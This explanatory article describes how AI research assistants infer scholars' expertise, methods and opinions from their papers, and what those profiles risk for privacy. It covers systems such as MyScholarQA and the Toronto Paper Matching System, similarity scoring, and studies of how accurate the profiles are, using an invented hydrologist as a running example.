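# How AI assistants infer researchers' expertise and preferences from their papers, and the privacy risks

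## What is an inferred researcher profile, and who makes one?

An inferred researcher profile is a description of a scholar that a computer system works out from evidence, usually the scholar's published papers. It may name the scholar's field, estimate how well they know it, and list their preferred methods, writing habits and opinions. AI assistants that run on large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text) can write such a profile in a few minutes and then use it for personalisation, which means adapting their output to a particular person. Employers and conference organisers profiled researchers long before this, with cruder tools and for other purposes.

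### From papers to an adapted answer

Ines Duarte, an invented hydrologist, models floods in small mountain catchments. She asks an assistant how people use neural networks to forecast floods. The assistant has no information about her, so it writes for a general reader. Its answer, about half of which she already knows, explains what a catchment is, why rain takes time to reach a river and what a neural network does, then describes some well-known forecasting systems for large rivers.

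Now suppose she first gives the assistant eight of her papers, and it draws up a profile. She builds physical models of runoff, estimates uncertainty with Bayesian statistics, and writes for hydrologists and the agencies that issue flood warnings. She thinks a forecast without an error range is of little use, and she has published nothing on machine learning. When she repeats her question, the assistant skips the hydrology and explains neural networks by comparing them with the models in her own papers. It gives most of the answer to methods that produce error ranges, and it looks for studies of small catchments. But one of the eight papers is about flood insurance, and Duarte only supplied its rainfall data. If the assistant carelessly profiled her as an insurance economist, it would tailor its answer to the wrong field.

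Some systems add a step between the profile and the output. They offer the user a list of proposed actions, which are changes the system could make to the planned report, such as adding a section on datasets. MyScholarQA, which Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) describe in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, works this way. It is a deep research agent, an AI system that answers a question by finding and reading many sources and writing a cited report. Such a report takes minutes to produce and a good while to read, so pitching it at the wrong level wastes more time than it would in a short chat.

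### What a profile may hold

Balepur and colleagues group their inferences into five categories: what researchers know, how they do research, how they write, whom they want to reach and what they believe. Some of these need much more guesswork than others. Duarte's field, methods and terminology appear in the text, and a program that counts words can pick up most of them. Her level of expertise is harder to infer, and her opinions are harder still. Expertise is hard to judge because a paper shows only what its authors collectively knew when they wrote it.

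Designers still try to infer researchers' opinions. *DeepConnect* (Feng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that helps researchers find collaborators in other fields and rehearse a first conversation with a simulated version of a potential collaborator. One test user, a medical researcher, asked a simulated scholar about data sharing and got a cautious answer that drew on privacy concerns in the real scholar's papers. The user thought the answer was accurate, but Feng and colleagues do not report asking the scholar. *MirrorMind* (2025) describes a more ambitious design in which a language model extracts a scientist's characteristic pattern of reasoning and revises it as new papers arrive.

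A system can also ask users what they want. Their answers are their stated preferences, while their revealed preferences are those inferred from their past choices. A publication list records choices, though funders, supervisors and co-authors made some of them. In *Methods and techniques of adaptive hypermedia*, Brusilovsky (1996) reviewed early systems of linked pages that changed to suit the reader, and held that users had to supply their background and preferences because a system could not deduce them. The review also repeats a warning from earlier researchers that a system is "twice unreliable" if it both models the user and adapts to that model without the user's influence. It can misjudge the user, and it can adapt badly even when it has judged correctly. Language models now guess at both background and preferences, and they can still make either error.

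A researcher's expertise also differs from their interests, since someone may know a topic thoroughly and be tired of it. *The Toronto Paper Matching System* (Charlin and Zemel, 2013) describes software that assigns conference submissions to reviewers. The paper separates "scores", in which reviewers rate their own expertise on a submission, from "bids", which express interest. A profile drawn from papers is likely to capture expertise better than interest. If the user can correct the profile, as in MyScholarQA, it combines what the system inferred with what the user stated.

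### Three situations

A profile raises different questions depending on who supplied the papers and whom it describes. In the simplest case, the user supplies them. Duarte picks eight, knows what the assistant will do with them, and can leave out the one on insurance. Even then, the profile may draw on papers the user didn't write. Balepur and colleagues let their interviewees bring papers they had written or wished they had written, papers that inspired them, or papers relevant to a current project.

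A service can also look up its user's papers without being asked. Duarte signs in with her name and university, and the assistant finds her record in a public index and tailors its first answer to her. The methods for this already exist. Reviewers could upload their own papers to the Toronto system, but Charlin and Zemel also let conference organisers fill a reviewer's archive for them, and added an option to crawl a Google Scholar page. *Scalable Scientific Interest Profiling Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a pipeline that collects a researcher's publications from PubMed, the index of biomedical literature, and writes the profile automatically. An unrequested look-up saves the user effort, but it removes the chance to choose the papers, and a user who isn't told about the profile may never learn that it exists.

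Finally, a third party can profile someone who does not use the service at all. Feng and colleagues took records of one university's researchers from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. When a user selects a professor, the system gives the language model GPT-5.1 the professor's name, fields and the abstracts of all their papers, and tells it to keep to those records and acknowledge when a topic falls outside them. The interface labels the result a simulated expert. Feng and colleagues report informed consent from the experts they interviewed and from the twelve researchers who tried the system, but none from the professors whose abstracts were used. The design in *MirrorMind* needs only an author identifier and a set of documents to produce an agent that other software can query. People profiled this way get no better answers in return and have no settings page on which to correct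 a mistake. Similar arrangements have led to disputes between scholars and companies over consent.

### Earlier ways of profiling researchers

In *Expertise Retrieval*, Balog, Fang and colleagues (2012) trace research on how people find and share expertise at work back to the 1960s. As knowledge management grew into a field in the 1990s, organisations such as Hewlett-Packard and the US National Security Agency ran directories of experts. Many directories asked employees to rate their own skills against a fixed list of keywords. This was tedious, and the entries soon went out of date, so developers turned to documents instead. One early system, P@noptic, combined all of an organisation's documents linked to a given person and searched them as a single text.

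From 2005 to 2008, the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which runs shared tests of search technology, included an expert-finding task, in which systems had to name the people who know about a given topic. Expert profiling is the reverse task of naming the topics a given person knows about. The expert-finding results are relevant to today's assistants. Some entrants wrote a description of each person in advance and searched the descriptions, while others searched for documents on the topic and then identified the people connected with them. According to Balog and colleagues, the second method generally worked better. A likely reason is that any ready-made description leaves out details that some later question will need.

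Conference organisers had a similar problem and a deadline of a few days. The Toronto Paper Matching System first served NIPS 2010, a machine-learning conference with 1,251 submissions in the data that Charlin and Zemel analyse, and by 2013 ten conferences had used it. It represents a reviewer by the words in the reviewer's papers. In its basic form, the score of reviewer *r* for submission *p* is

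score(*r*, *p*) = Σ log *f*(*r*, *w*), with the sum running over every word *w* in the submission.

Here *f*(*r*, *w*) is roughly the share of the words in the reviewer's papers that are *w*. The system blends in the word's frequency across the whole collection, because otherwise a single word the reviewer had never used would ruin the score. Duarte would rank high among the possible reviewers for a submission full of her usual vocabulary. *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem* (2023) still treats this kind of similarity score, typically between the submission and the reviewer's past papers, as the key component of automated assignment.

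Paper recommendation uses the same comparison to rank papers for a person. ICML 2012, another machine-learning conference, tried showing reviewers ranked lists of submissions. Reviewers who used lists from the word-counting method were slightly more likely than the others to prefer their lists to the ordinary interface, though Charlin and Zemel think the difference was probably not statistically significant.

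Adaptive hypermedia, the subject of Brusilovsky's review, contributed the idea of changing the text itself. Its systems repeatedly collected data about the user, built a model of the user from the data and adapted the page to the model. The model could be a stereotype, such as novice or expert, or an "overlay", which stored an estimate of the user's knowledge of every concept in the subject. An overlay allowed finer changes, such as comparing a new concept with one the user already knew, but designers found it hard to fill in for a new user.

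Large language models changed the form of the profile. Recommender systems commonly represent a user's tastes as an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Users with similar tastes get similar lists, but people cannot read or correct them. In *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022) proposed replacing the embedding with a written summary short and clear enough for the user to review and edit. The user could then delete a passing interest that the system had mistaken for a lasting one, or add an ambition that their past behaviour didn't show.

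In *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024), a language model wrote profiles from users' reviews, and recommendations based on these profiles performed comparably to popular recommender models. The system could not act on anything the profiles left out, and most of them listed only likes because most of the ratings were favourable. *CURP* (2026) encodes a scholar's publication history as learned codes and puts those in the prompt instead of a written description, so Duarte could not proofread her profile.

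### Why papers attract designers, and why they are odd evidence

Papers are public, carry a name, and exist before a researcher first uses the assistant. That makes them attractive for a cold start, when a system must adapt to a user before it has seen that user do anything. How much they help is less certain. Charlin and Zemel tested several ways of predicting how reviewers at ICML 2012 would rate their own expertise on each submission. A method that used other ratings and no text had a typical error of 1.09, slightly worse than the 1.07 from making the same guess every time. A method that used the words of the submissions reduced the error to 1.01. Adding the reviewers' own papers, along with some pooling of information across reviewers, reduced it to 0.99, so most of the gain from text did not come from the reviewers' papers. The test was also not a cold start, because the reviewers had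 already supplied an average of 29 ratings each.

Balog and colleagues note that people commonly describe expertise as tacit knowledge, which people carry in their minds, and that a system can access it only through documents. To find the right documents, the system must first do author disambiguation, which means deciding which papers belong to which of several people with the same or similar names.

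Co-authorship also makes it harder to infer one researcher's profile from a paper. The pipeline in *Scalable Scientific Interest Profiling Using Large Language Models* filters papers by the researcher's position in the author list. This is sensible in biomedicine, where the first author has usually done most of the work and the last usually leads the group. But in mathematics and much of economics, authors appear in alphabetical order, so position doesn't indicate their roles. Writing style is also hard to attribute to one person, because co-authors, reviewers and copy-editors all change sentences. An apparent habit of Duarte's may be a journal's house style.

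Papers also age. Feng and colleagues handle this with a weight for each paper:

weight = α + (1 − α) · e^(−λ · age)

Age is the number of years between the paper and the newest one in the dataset, λ sets how fast the weight falls, and α, set to 0.5, is the minimum weight. A new paper therefore counts in full and the oldest counts for at least half. Six users compared the resulting rankings of candidates with rankings that ignored age. They rated the weighted version higher for recent expertise (4.50 against 4.00 out of 5) and about the same for fit to the task (4.50 against 4.58). The weighting can move an old paper down the list, but it cannot detect that the author has changed her mind. If Duarte's thesis relied on a method she has since abandoned and never written about again, the thesis still counts in favour of that method.

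### Tests without users

Only researchers can determine whether a profile helps them, but most developers do not ask them. Developers instead use offline evaluation, testing on stored or simulated data without live users. Many also use an LLM judge, a large language model that rates another system's output in place of a person. Both methods are cheap and easy to repeat, and they can catch obvious faults, such as a citation that does not support its claim. Balepur and colleagues surveyed 31 papers on personalisation from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. All 31 tested their methods offline, 17 used LLM judges, and two ran studies with real end users.

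Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later built a more elaborate simulation, *PersonaScienceBench*. They gave AI agents 200 scientific tasks and had a language model play the researcher whom the agent could consult. The simulated researcher followed one of four profiles, each typically with around 200 attributes; one was an agronomist who preferred detailed guidance and familiar methods. The agent never saw the profile and had to infer the researcher's preferences from the conversation. In the runs that Wu and colleagues analysed most closely, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was both the agent and the simulated researcher, and it also did any grading that required a language model. The agent scored 46.2 out of 100 on average with the profiles and 44.9 without them, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. Wu and colleagues caution that their way of building profiles does not establish that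 a simulated collaborator represents any particular real researcher. For example, a model simulating Duarte from her papers could not correct the assumption that she still uses her thesis method, which she gave up years ago.

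## How does a system turn papers into a profile?

To profile Ines Duarte, the invented hydrologist, a system collects her papers, checks that she wrote them and decides which ones count. It then converts them into a form that software can compare or a language model can read, infers her traits, and uses those traits when answering her question. Mistakes in early steps carry into later ones. For example, if the system mistakenly includes papers by another I. Duarte, the language model will summarise them as fluently as it summarises hers.

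### Collecting papers and settling authorship

What a system can infer depends on how much of each paper it collects. Titles and subject terms are enough to identify Duarte's field, but her habit of putting an error range beside every forecast may show only in the full text. The pipeline in *Scalable Scientific Interest Profiling Using Large Language Models*, which profiled 595 faculty members at Columbia University, downloads titles, abstracts and Medical Subject Headings, the standard subject terms in PubMed records. MyScholarQA uses paragraphs from the papers, so Balepur and colleagues asked their interviewees for open-access papers, which gives researchers who publish mainly behind paywalls fewer papers to choose from.

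Author disambiguation comes next. When a scholar had a common name, the Columbia team added the scholar's institution to the search. This separates two researchers named I. Duarte if they work at different universities, but not if they work at the same one. It could also miss papers that either of them published before changing jobs.

MyScholarQA avoids the problem of shared names by letting users pick the papers. Because some of those papers may be other people's, Balepur and colleagues instruct the model to write "Your papers use red-teaming" (deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave) instead of "You use red-teaming". The first sentence is true whoever wrote the papers, but it doesn't show whether the user could do the red-teaming. This distinction is easy to lose in the next stage, because the prompt introduces the same sentences as inferences about the user.

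### Choosing which papers count

The Columbia pipeline keeps papers from the past decade on which the researcher is among the first three or last three authors. This authorship rule excludes nobody on a paper with six or fewer authors, so if Duarte was fourth of five on the flood insurance paper, it stays in her profile. On a paper with ten authors, the rule drops the paper from the profiles of the middle four, one of whom may have done all the statistics.

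The ten-year limit is also imprecise. If Duarte finished her thesis twelve years ago, the limit correctly removes the method she has since abandoned, but it would also remove an equally old paper that introduced a method she still uses every week. A user who picks her own papers can tell the two apart.

Some researchers have published too much for a model to read at once. One team used 167 Columbia faculty members' own descriptions of their work for comparison, and 29 of those faculty members had at least 120 publications. Its model, GPT-4o-mini, accepts up to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, too few for all the abstracts of a senior scholar with hundreds of papers. So the team first sorted the abstracts by topic, using a statistical method that finds words likely to occur together. The model condensed each topic into a short paragraph and then summarised the paragraphs.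 Repeated summarising tends to favour recurring themes, so a single recent paper that marks a change of direction can easily disappear.

### Keywords, embeddings and sentences

A keyword profile is the simplest kind, and it is transparent because a researcher can read the list and spot a wrong term. *Author–topic profiles for academic search* (2018) describes a version that stores the terms in a graph, a network of linked items. The system takes the first 1,000 documents that a search returns and reorders them using ten measures of how well each document matches the graph, which gave a small but significant improvement over the best earlier method. However, a keyword list doesn't record how a person is connected to a term. "Insurance" on Duarte's list would not show that she only supplied the rainfall data. A program that matches exact words will also miss a paper on "inundation" when her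 list contains "flood".

Embeddings handle synonyms better. A trained model should give "inundation" and "flood" similar lists of numbers, and software can quickly compare one researcher's list with those of many papers. Embeddings can also represent more than text. Kasela et al. (2025) built user models from the content of papers and the citations between them, and tested the models on academic search in four domains. Their approach beat the other models in three domains. Its largest lead over the runner-up was 10%, on a measure that rewards placing relevant papers near the top of the first 100 results.

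A profile written in sentences can state what keywords leave out, for example "Your papers supply rainfall data to studies of flood insurance." Duarte can also read and correct this kind of profile, unlike an embedding. *SciNUP*, a dataset of written profiles generated from authors' publication histories, is based on the same idea. But writing sentences requires more interpretation. A keyword taken from a paper at least appeared there, whereas a language model can write a plausible sentence that no paper supports.

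Developers often combine these forms. In one version of the Columbia pipeline, the team gave GPT-4o-mini only subject terms, divided into health topics and methods, and had it write one sentence about each group. Balepur and colleagues used sentences for MyScholarQA's profiles and embeddings to build the simulated users they tested it on.

### Comparing texts with cosine similarity

The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. For embeddings *a* and *b*,

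cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ *a*ᵢ² · √Σ *b*ᵢ²)

The top of the fraction multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adds up the results. Dividing by the product of the two embeddings' magnitudes keeps large numbers alone from producing a high score. The result is 1 for embeddings that point the same way, 0 for embeddings at right angles and −1 for embeddings that point in opposite directions.

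Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose Duarte's question about neural networks and floods has the embedding (1, 2, 2), and her paper on flood forecasts for a small catchment has (2, −1, 2). The products are 2, −2 and 4, which add up to 4. Each list has length √9 = 3. The similarity is therefore 4 / (3 × 3), or 0.44. The same calculation for two more of her papers gives lower scores:

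| Duarte's paper | Invented embedding | Similarity to her question |
|---|---|---|
| Flood forecasts for a small catchment | (2, −1, 2) | 0.44 |
| Errors in rain-gauge readings | (1, 2, −2) | 0.11 |
| Flood insurance | (2, −2, 1) | 0.00 |

To describe Duarte as a whole, a system has to reduce her three papers to one score, and it can do this in several reasonable ways. Using only her highest-scoring paper gives 0.44, averaging the three scores gives 0.19, and averaging the three embeddings before comparing the result with the question gives 0.32.

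### Why similarity is only a proxy for expertise

Balepur and colleagues used cosine similarity to sort simulated users by expertise. The users were computer scientists represented by their papers, each the first author of at least three papers in a collection of conference papers. Balepur and colleagues aimed to match each of 200 questions from a benchmark for research agents with one user at each of three levels of expertise. They used embeddings from a model called GRIT-LM to compare the question with the user's papers. A similarity of up to 0.2 counted as low expertise, above 0.2 and up to 0.35 as medium, and above 0.35 as high. They left out a level when no author fitted it, which resulted in 572 pairs of questions and users out of a possible 600.

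They do not state how they combined the scores of a user's papers, so anyone rebuilding the test set could give the same user a different level of expertise from the same papers. With Duarte's invented numbers, her best paper would put her in the high group, the averaged embeddings in the medium group and the averaged scores in the low group. The cut-offs also would not transfer safely to another embedding model, because typical scores differ between models.

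Even with a settled formula, the score would measure whether the papers and the question are about similar things, rather than how much the researcher knows. Duarte's forecasting paper resembles her question because both are about floods, but she is asking because she doesn't know the other half of the subject, neural networks. The score also shows little about depth, since a student's first paper on a topic may score the same as one by someone who has worked on it for thirty years. An expert who has never published on a topic, perhaps because she works on it in industry, would score low.

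In an appendix, Balepur and colleagues call the same three groups low, medium and high "similarity", which is a better name. When DeepSeek-V3 proposed personalised actions, an LLM judge found 76.5% compatible with the question for users in the high group, 72% in the medium group and 69% in the low group. A profile seems less helpful when the question is far from the user's papers, regardless of how much the user knows about it.

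A system can also ask researchers to rate their own expertise. In *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026), a five-week study that used MyScholarQA to write the reports, 19 computer science researchers rated their expertise from 1 to 5 for each question. People misjudge themselves, but such a rating is at least about expertise. Duarte could give herself a 1 for neural networks even if her papers suggested a 5.

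### What MyScholarQA infers

Balepur and colleagues released their paper on MyScholarQA in March 2026 and published it in July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. MyScholarQA is a useful full example because the paper includes the system's main prompts. In the interview study, each user chose five papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, read paragraphs from the user's papers and wrote the profile in three to five minutes.

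The profile contains 25 inferences, five under each of five headings. Balepur and colleagues adapted the headings from *Step-back Profiling* (2024), which condenses an author's past work into a short profile for use in scientific writing. The right-hand column below shows what the model might write about Duarte.

| Heading | What the model looks for | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Topics, methods and earlier work the researcher knows or doesn't know | Your papers apply Bayesian statistics to runoff but do not use machine learning. |
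| Research style | Preferred questions, methods and ways of collecting data | Your papers study one small catchment closely, where many others compare large rivers. |
| Writing style | Structure, tone, explanations and personal quirks | Your papers describe a particular flood before introducing any theory. |
| Audience | Intended readers and what they should already know | Your papers address agencies that decide when to issue flood warnings. |
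| Positions | Claims, and ethical, political or philosophical commitments | Your papers treat a forecast without an error range as incomplete. |

Positions include more than scientific opinions, so a model following the definition might record Duarte's view of government spending on flood defences. She may not expect a literature tool to keep that view.

Below each inference, the model explains how each relevant paper supports it, giving the paper's title and the numbers of the paragraphs it used. When Balepur and colleagues tried an early version on five computer science students, one wanted to know how the system had reached its conclusions about them. With the citations, Duarte can check the paragraphs herself, though they may reflect a co-author's habit or something true of one paper but not of her work in general.

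Balepur and colleagues also wrote rules to keep the model from filling the profile with obvious generalities. Nearly every computer science conference paper has a related-work section and a list of contributions, so the prompt excludes both as evidence of writing style, along with limitations sections, tables, figures and footnotes. The model must describe an audience more specifically than by field and leave out opinions that everyone working on a topic shares. For example, it would be too general to record that a researcher thinks bias in AI is harmful, but the model could record that the researcher thinks it is harmful because it causes mistrust in high-stakes settings. Some interviewees still found field conventions in their profiles.

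A few of the rules encourage the model to go beyond its evidence. If a trait is not obviously distinctive, the model must explain how the researcher differs from most others in the field. The prompt supplies only the papers the researcher chose, so the model has to base any comparison on what it learned in training. The prompt also encourages the model to infer what researchers do not know, do or prefer, but five papers are weak evidence of that. Duarte, for example, may have taught a course on neural networks without publishing anything about them. The model must also use every paper at least once, so it has to infer something from the insurance paper if Duarte includes it.

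She can then rewrite any inference or switch it off. This is the most direct safeguard against a bad inference, but it takes work. Interview participants were given about 45 minutes to review their profiles, far longer than most users are likely to spend on a new tool. MyScholarQA keeps the edited profile for later questions, so Duarte needs to correct an error only once, but any error she overlooks also remains.

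### From profile to report

Many research systems do not build a profile of the researcher. In *Personalized Auto-Research*, Ni, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2026) argue that the leading AI "co-scientists", which generate hypotheses, design experiments and draft papers, ignore the individual scientist who will use the results. They point out that what counts as novel or feasible depends partly on a researcher's previous work.

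When Duarte asks her question, MyScholarQA gives it to a language model along with her edited profile, and the model proposes actions, or ways to tailor the report. A separate prompt without the profile produces generic suggestions, which are useful if she asks about an unfamiliar field. The actions can change what the report covers, how it explains things, how narrowly it interprets the question and which research ideas it offers. Each action follows a fixed pattern, and one of Duarte's might read, "I can add a section on neural networks that give error ranges, which might help you compare them with your own models."

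Balepur and colleagues tell the model to make specific suggestions when the question is close to the profile and broad ones when it is not. At least one suggestion must save the user time, for instance by leaving out a section or a definition. About a third of the suggestions should help the user apply the findings to their own research. With these instructions, the profile does more than filter topics. Duarte's interest in error ranges, for example, can affect the search, the outline and the explanations.

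Duarte selects the actions she wants and can edit them. The steps that write the report receive her question and the chosen actions, but not her profile, so she has had the chance to read every instruction that the profile contributed. If she rejects all the personalised actions, her papers do not influence the report.

Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, turns the question and the actions into several search queries. The system retrieves papers from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic literature, ranks them, extracts evidence and groups it into sections. It then writes the sections in turn, with citations, and uses a different colour to highlight the text written for each action. If Duarte chose the section on error ranges, the system can search for relevant methods, reserve a place for them in the outline and mark the finished text for her.

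Balepur and colleagues tested whether all these steps needed the actions as input. According to an LLM judge, the reports followed 85% of the actions when every step received them, and 65% when a single prompt produced the whole report. The share also fell as the number of actions grew, from 85% with four to 78% with thirty. These results come from single runs, and a reader might not value an action even if the judge finds it in the report.

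### One question, two readers

In *DRACULA*, Balepur and colleagues generate actions from papers using a prompt that includes an example of how expertise should change an answer. If a cybersecurity researcher asks for papers on genetic sequencing, the model should probably offer more background, either by adding an introductory section or by using simple terms. For an expert in the topic, it should offer to go straight to the main content and leave basic terms undefined.

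Suppose a security researcher and a geneticist both ask how laboratories catch errors in sequencing data. The security researcher's report might start by explaining that many machines read DNA as short, overlapping fragments. If one fragment differs from most of the others at some position, the machine may have misread it. The report could compare this with error-correcting codes, which the researcher probably knows and which also use repetition to detect mistakes. The geneticist's report could open with the error rates of particular methods and use "read depth", the number of fragments covering a position, without defining it. The facts about sequencing should be the same in both reports.

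The profile should not change the report's subject, either. Balepur and colleagues warn the model against what they call hyper-personalising, such as covering physics in a report for a physicist who asked about medicine. By the same reasoning, the security researcher who asked about sequencing errors should not get a report on hackers stealing genetic data.

People who know a subject sometimes still want a report to define its terms. One participant in *DRACULA* chose an action that would begin a report with short definitions of fall detection (technology that notices when someone has fallen) because it suited the people who would read the report. Five months later, the same participant rejected the action, explaining that they "already know what a fall is". The participant planned to share the report the first time, but to read it alone the second time. Duarte's papers show that she knows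 what a catchment is, but she may still want the definition if she plans to send the report to a town council.

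## How accurate are the profiles?

A profile can match a researcher's papers and still be wrong about the researcher. The statement "Your papers do not use machine learning" is true of Ines Duarte's publications, but if she has taught a course on neural networks, an assistant that explains them from scratch has misjudged her. Accuracy therefore depends on what the profile is compared with. The Columbia team compared profiles with researchers' own descriptions of their work. The developers of MyScholarQA compared them with the papers, and then asked users. An older study tested whether a person's papers can predict which technical terms they know. This is the closest of the three to what Duarte's assistant needs to work out.

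### Profiles against researchers' own descriptions

*Scalable Scientific Interest Profiling Using Large Language Models* covered 595 faculty members, 167 of whom had a description of their own research on the university's website. The study compared each description with two profiles written by GPT-4o-mini, one based on the abstracts of the person's papers and the other on the papers' Medical Subject Headings. Only 34 of the 167 people were assistant professors, while 105 were full professors, so the comparison provides little evidence about researchers early in their careers.

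The team began with three standard measures of how many words and phrases two texts share. Both kinds of profile scored below 15 out of 100. To test the measures, the team had a language model paraphrase the researchers' descriptions. The paraphrases kept the meaning but did not score significantly higher than the profiles, so a good profile in different words can score as low as a bad one.

The team then used BERTScore, which compares embeddings of words instead of the words themselves. It finds the closest match for each word by cosine similarity and averages the results in both directions:

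precision = average similarity of each word in the machine's profile to its closest match in the researcher's description

recall = average similarity of each word in the researcher's description to its closest match in the machine's profile

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A profile that said "flood" where Duarte wrote "inundation" would get most of the credit. Precision falls when the profile includes things she didn't mention, and recall falls when it leaves out things she did. The average F1 was 0.555 for profiles from abstracts, 0.542 for profiles from subject headings, and 0.851 for the paraphrases. The team concluded that the profiles captured related ideas but missed some topics.

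The paraphrases show what a very good score looks like, but the study has no equivalent for a bad one because the team did not compare profiles with the descriptions of other researchers. Two neuroscientists use much of the same vocabulary, so one's profile might score fairly well against the other's web page. It is therefore unclear how much of the 0.55 reflects the individual. BERTScore also doesn't check facts, so a sentence saying that Duarte relies on Bayesian statistics would probably score about the same as one saying that she avoids them.

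The researchers' own descriptions are an imperfect standard too. The team notes that online profiles are often out of date, so if Duarte wrote hers five years ago, an accurate account of her current work would score lower. The team also took 192 subject-heading terms that appeared only in the researchers' descriptions as evidence that people are better at abstraction. But those terms include "Boston", "Kansas", "hope" and "friends", which look more like biography and ordinary prose.

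In a more direct test, four senior members of the team rated the profiles of 18 randomly chosen researchers. Each profile received ratings from three of them, for a total of 54 ratings of each type.

| Text | BERTScore F1 | Good or excellent overall | Good or excellent for factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile from subject headings | 0.542 | 42 of 54 | 37 of 54 |
| Profile from abstracts | 0.555 | 6 of 54 | 21 of 54 |
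| Researcher's own description | (the standard) | 54 of 54 | 54 of 54 |

The raters strongly preferred the profiles from subject headings, although the ones from abstracts had slightly higher BERTScores. A developer who relied on BERTScore would have chosen the version that the raters liked less. The raters' main complaint was that the profiles from abstracts were "too detailed", which they marked in 38 of 54 ratings.

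These ratings are rough because they cover only 18 people and the raters sometimes disagreed widely. One profile generated from subject headings was rated good, fair and very poor. The team shuffled the order of the texts, but the raters still recognised the researcher's own description 52 times out of 54, probably because the prompt for the subject-heading profiles told the model to begin "This researcher mainly focused on". Knowing which text the researcher wrote may have influenced the scores. The team also did not ask the researchers to rate their own profiles, though they would have been the best judges of factual accuracy.

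One of the paper's examples shows a typical mistake. The lab of Chunhua Weng, one of the authors, develops ways to make clinical trials more efficient, including better rules for who can join COVID-19 trials. GPT-4o-mini used the subject headings to write that the researcher mainly focused on "behavioral and psychological mechanisms related to COVID-19 and other viral infections". The profile's second sentence, about medical informatics and electronic health records, was much closer. As with Duarte's insurance paper, the subject headings gave the papers' topics but not their authors' contributions. GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model, and a newer one would probably write a better profile, but no model can identify contributions that are missing from its input.

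### Profiles against the papers

Balepur and colleagues tested four language models on MyScholarQA's profiles before showing the system to interviewees. The test used simulated users, so it could only check whether each inference agreed with the papers it cited.

| Model | Inferences that did not contradict the cited papers | Cited papers that supported the inference | Specificity, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
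| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.1% | 97.4% | 3.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.5% | 97.4% | 4.12 |
| OpenAI o3 | 88.6% | 91.8% | 4.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 80.7% | 3.56 |

No real users were involved, so the 97.1% figure does not mean that Gemini was right about 97% of users' traits. Vague claims are also less likely to contradict the papers. "Your papers study rivers" would pass the test for Duarte and for thousands of other people. Claude and o3 made more specific claims than Gemini and contradicted the papers more often, though DeepSeek-R1 was both the least specific and the most often contradicted.

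An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the inferences. When one of the paper's authors rated a sample of them without seeing the judge's answers, the two agreed 88.3% of the time. That leaves 11.7% disagreement, which is larger than Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over Claude of less than five percentage points. The judge also came from the same model family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may have raised that model's score. The results are good evidence that DeepSeek-R1 was worse at this task, but much weaker evidence for the order of the other three models.

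### What users objected to

For the interviews, Balepur and colleagues hired 21 computer science researchers through Upwork, a freelancing website. All of them already used deep research agents. Each brought five papers and three questions to a 90-minute session. They spent about half the session on the profile, thinking aloud as they switched off or rewrote poor inferences, though one participant spent the whole session on it.

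Participants were satisfied with 73% of the items they rated, which included profiles, proposed actions and the resulting reports. One of the paper's authors read all 1,044 judgments and labelled the reasons for dissatisfaction. Another checked 60 of the labels and agreed with 90% of them. Most of the complaints about profiles involved four kinds of error. The examples below are invented.

| Error | Share of complaints about profiles | What it might look like for Duarte |
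|---|---|---|
| Wrong terms or details for the field | 27.6% | The profile calls her mountain catchments "drainage systems", as if she worked on city sewers. |
| Overclaiming | 17.9% | "Your papers study flood insurance", although only one does. |
| Field conventions | 12.8% | "Your papers compare forecasts with measured river levels", as most papers on forecasting do. |
| False contrasts | 12.2% | "Your papers use physical models, not statistics", although she uses both. |

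The remaining complaints concerned inferences that were true but unimportant, too strongly worded, in the wrong tone, implausible for anyone, or in conflict with other parts of the profile. The percentages for all nine categories add up to 100%, so they are shares of the complaints, not of all inferences. If participants complained about profiles as often as they complained overall, wrong terms would affect about 7% of inferences, or roughly two in a profile of 25.

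The prompt may have caused some of the false contrasts, because it required comparisons with other researchers but included none of their papers. Models sometimes invent a contrast when they have to produce one without evidence.

Participants could bring other people's papers instead of their own, and the results do not separate the two cases, so the 73% doesn't measure how well a system infers someone's expertise from their own publications. A user who brings five papers she admires on a topic new to her may be pleased with a profile that describes them well, even if she has never used their methods. Participants also knew why they had picked each paper, information that a service looking up Duarte's publication list would lack.

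The study also did not have participants rate someone else's profile for comparison. Some inferences may have pleased them because they would have pleased almost any computer scientist. The complaints about field conventions suggest that people notice such generic inferences at least sometimes.

### Could an LLM judge have found the errors?

Interviews are slow and expensive, so Balepur and colleagues tested whether LLM judges could predict the participants' reactions. For each kind of error, they paired each output that a participant had disliked for that reason with two that the same person had liked, one chosen at random and one that closely resembled the disliked output in style. Four models then predicted whether the participant had liked or disliked each output. The models received the papers and other material that the participant had seen, a definition of the error and six worked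 examples.

People liked two-thirds of the outputs, so a judge could score about 67% by always predicting "liked". None of the four models did significantly better than this kind of constant guess for profiles, actions or reports. Neither giving them fewer examples nor removing the definitions made much difference.

The judges may still have had some ability. Balepur and colleagues tested some kinds of error on only about 50 examples, so a judge modestly better than guessing could easily have failed to reach statistical significance. They also suggest that a model trained on many more users' reactions might succeed, but the judges they tested could not replace the interviews. Comparing an inference with a paper can reveal a contradiction, but it can't show whether Duarte cares about an inference that is true.

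### Predicting which terms a researcher knows

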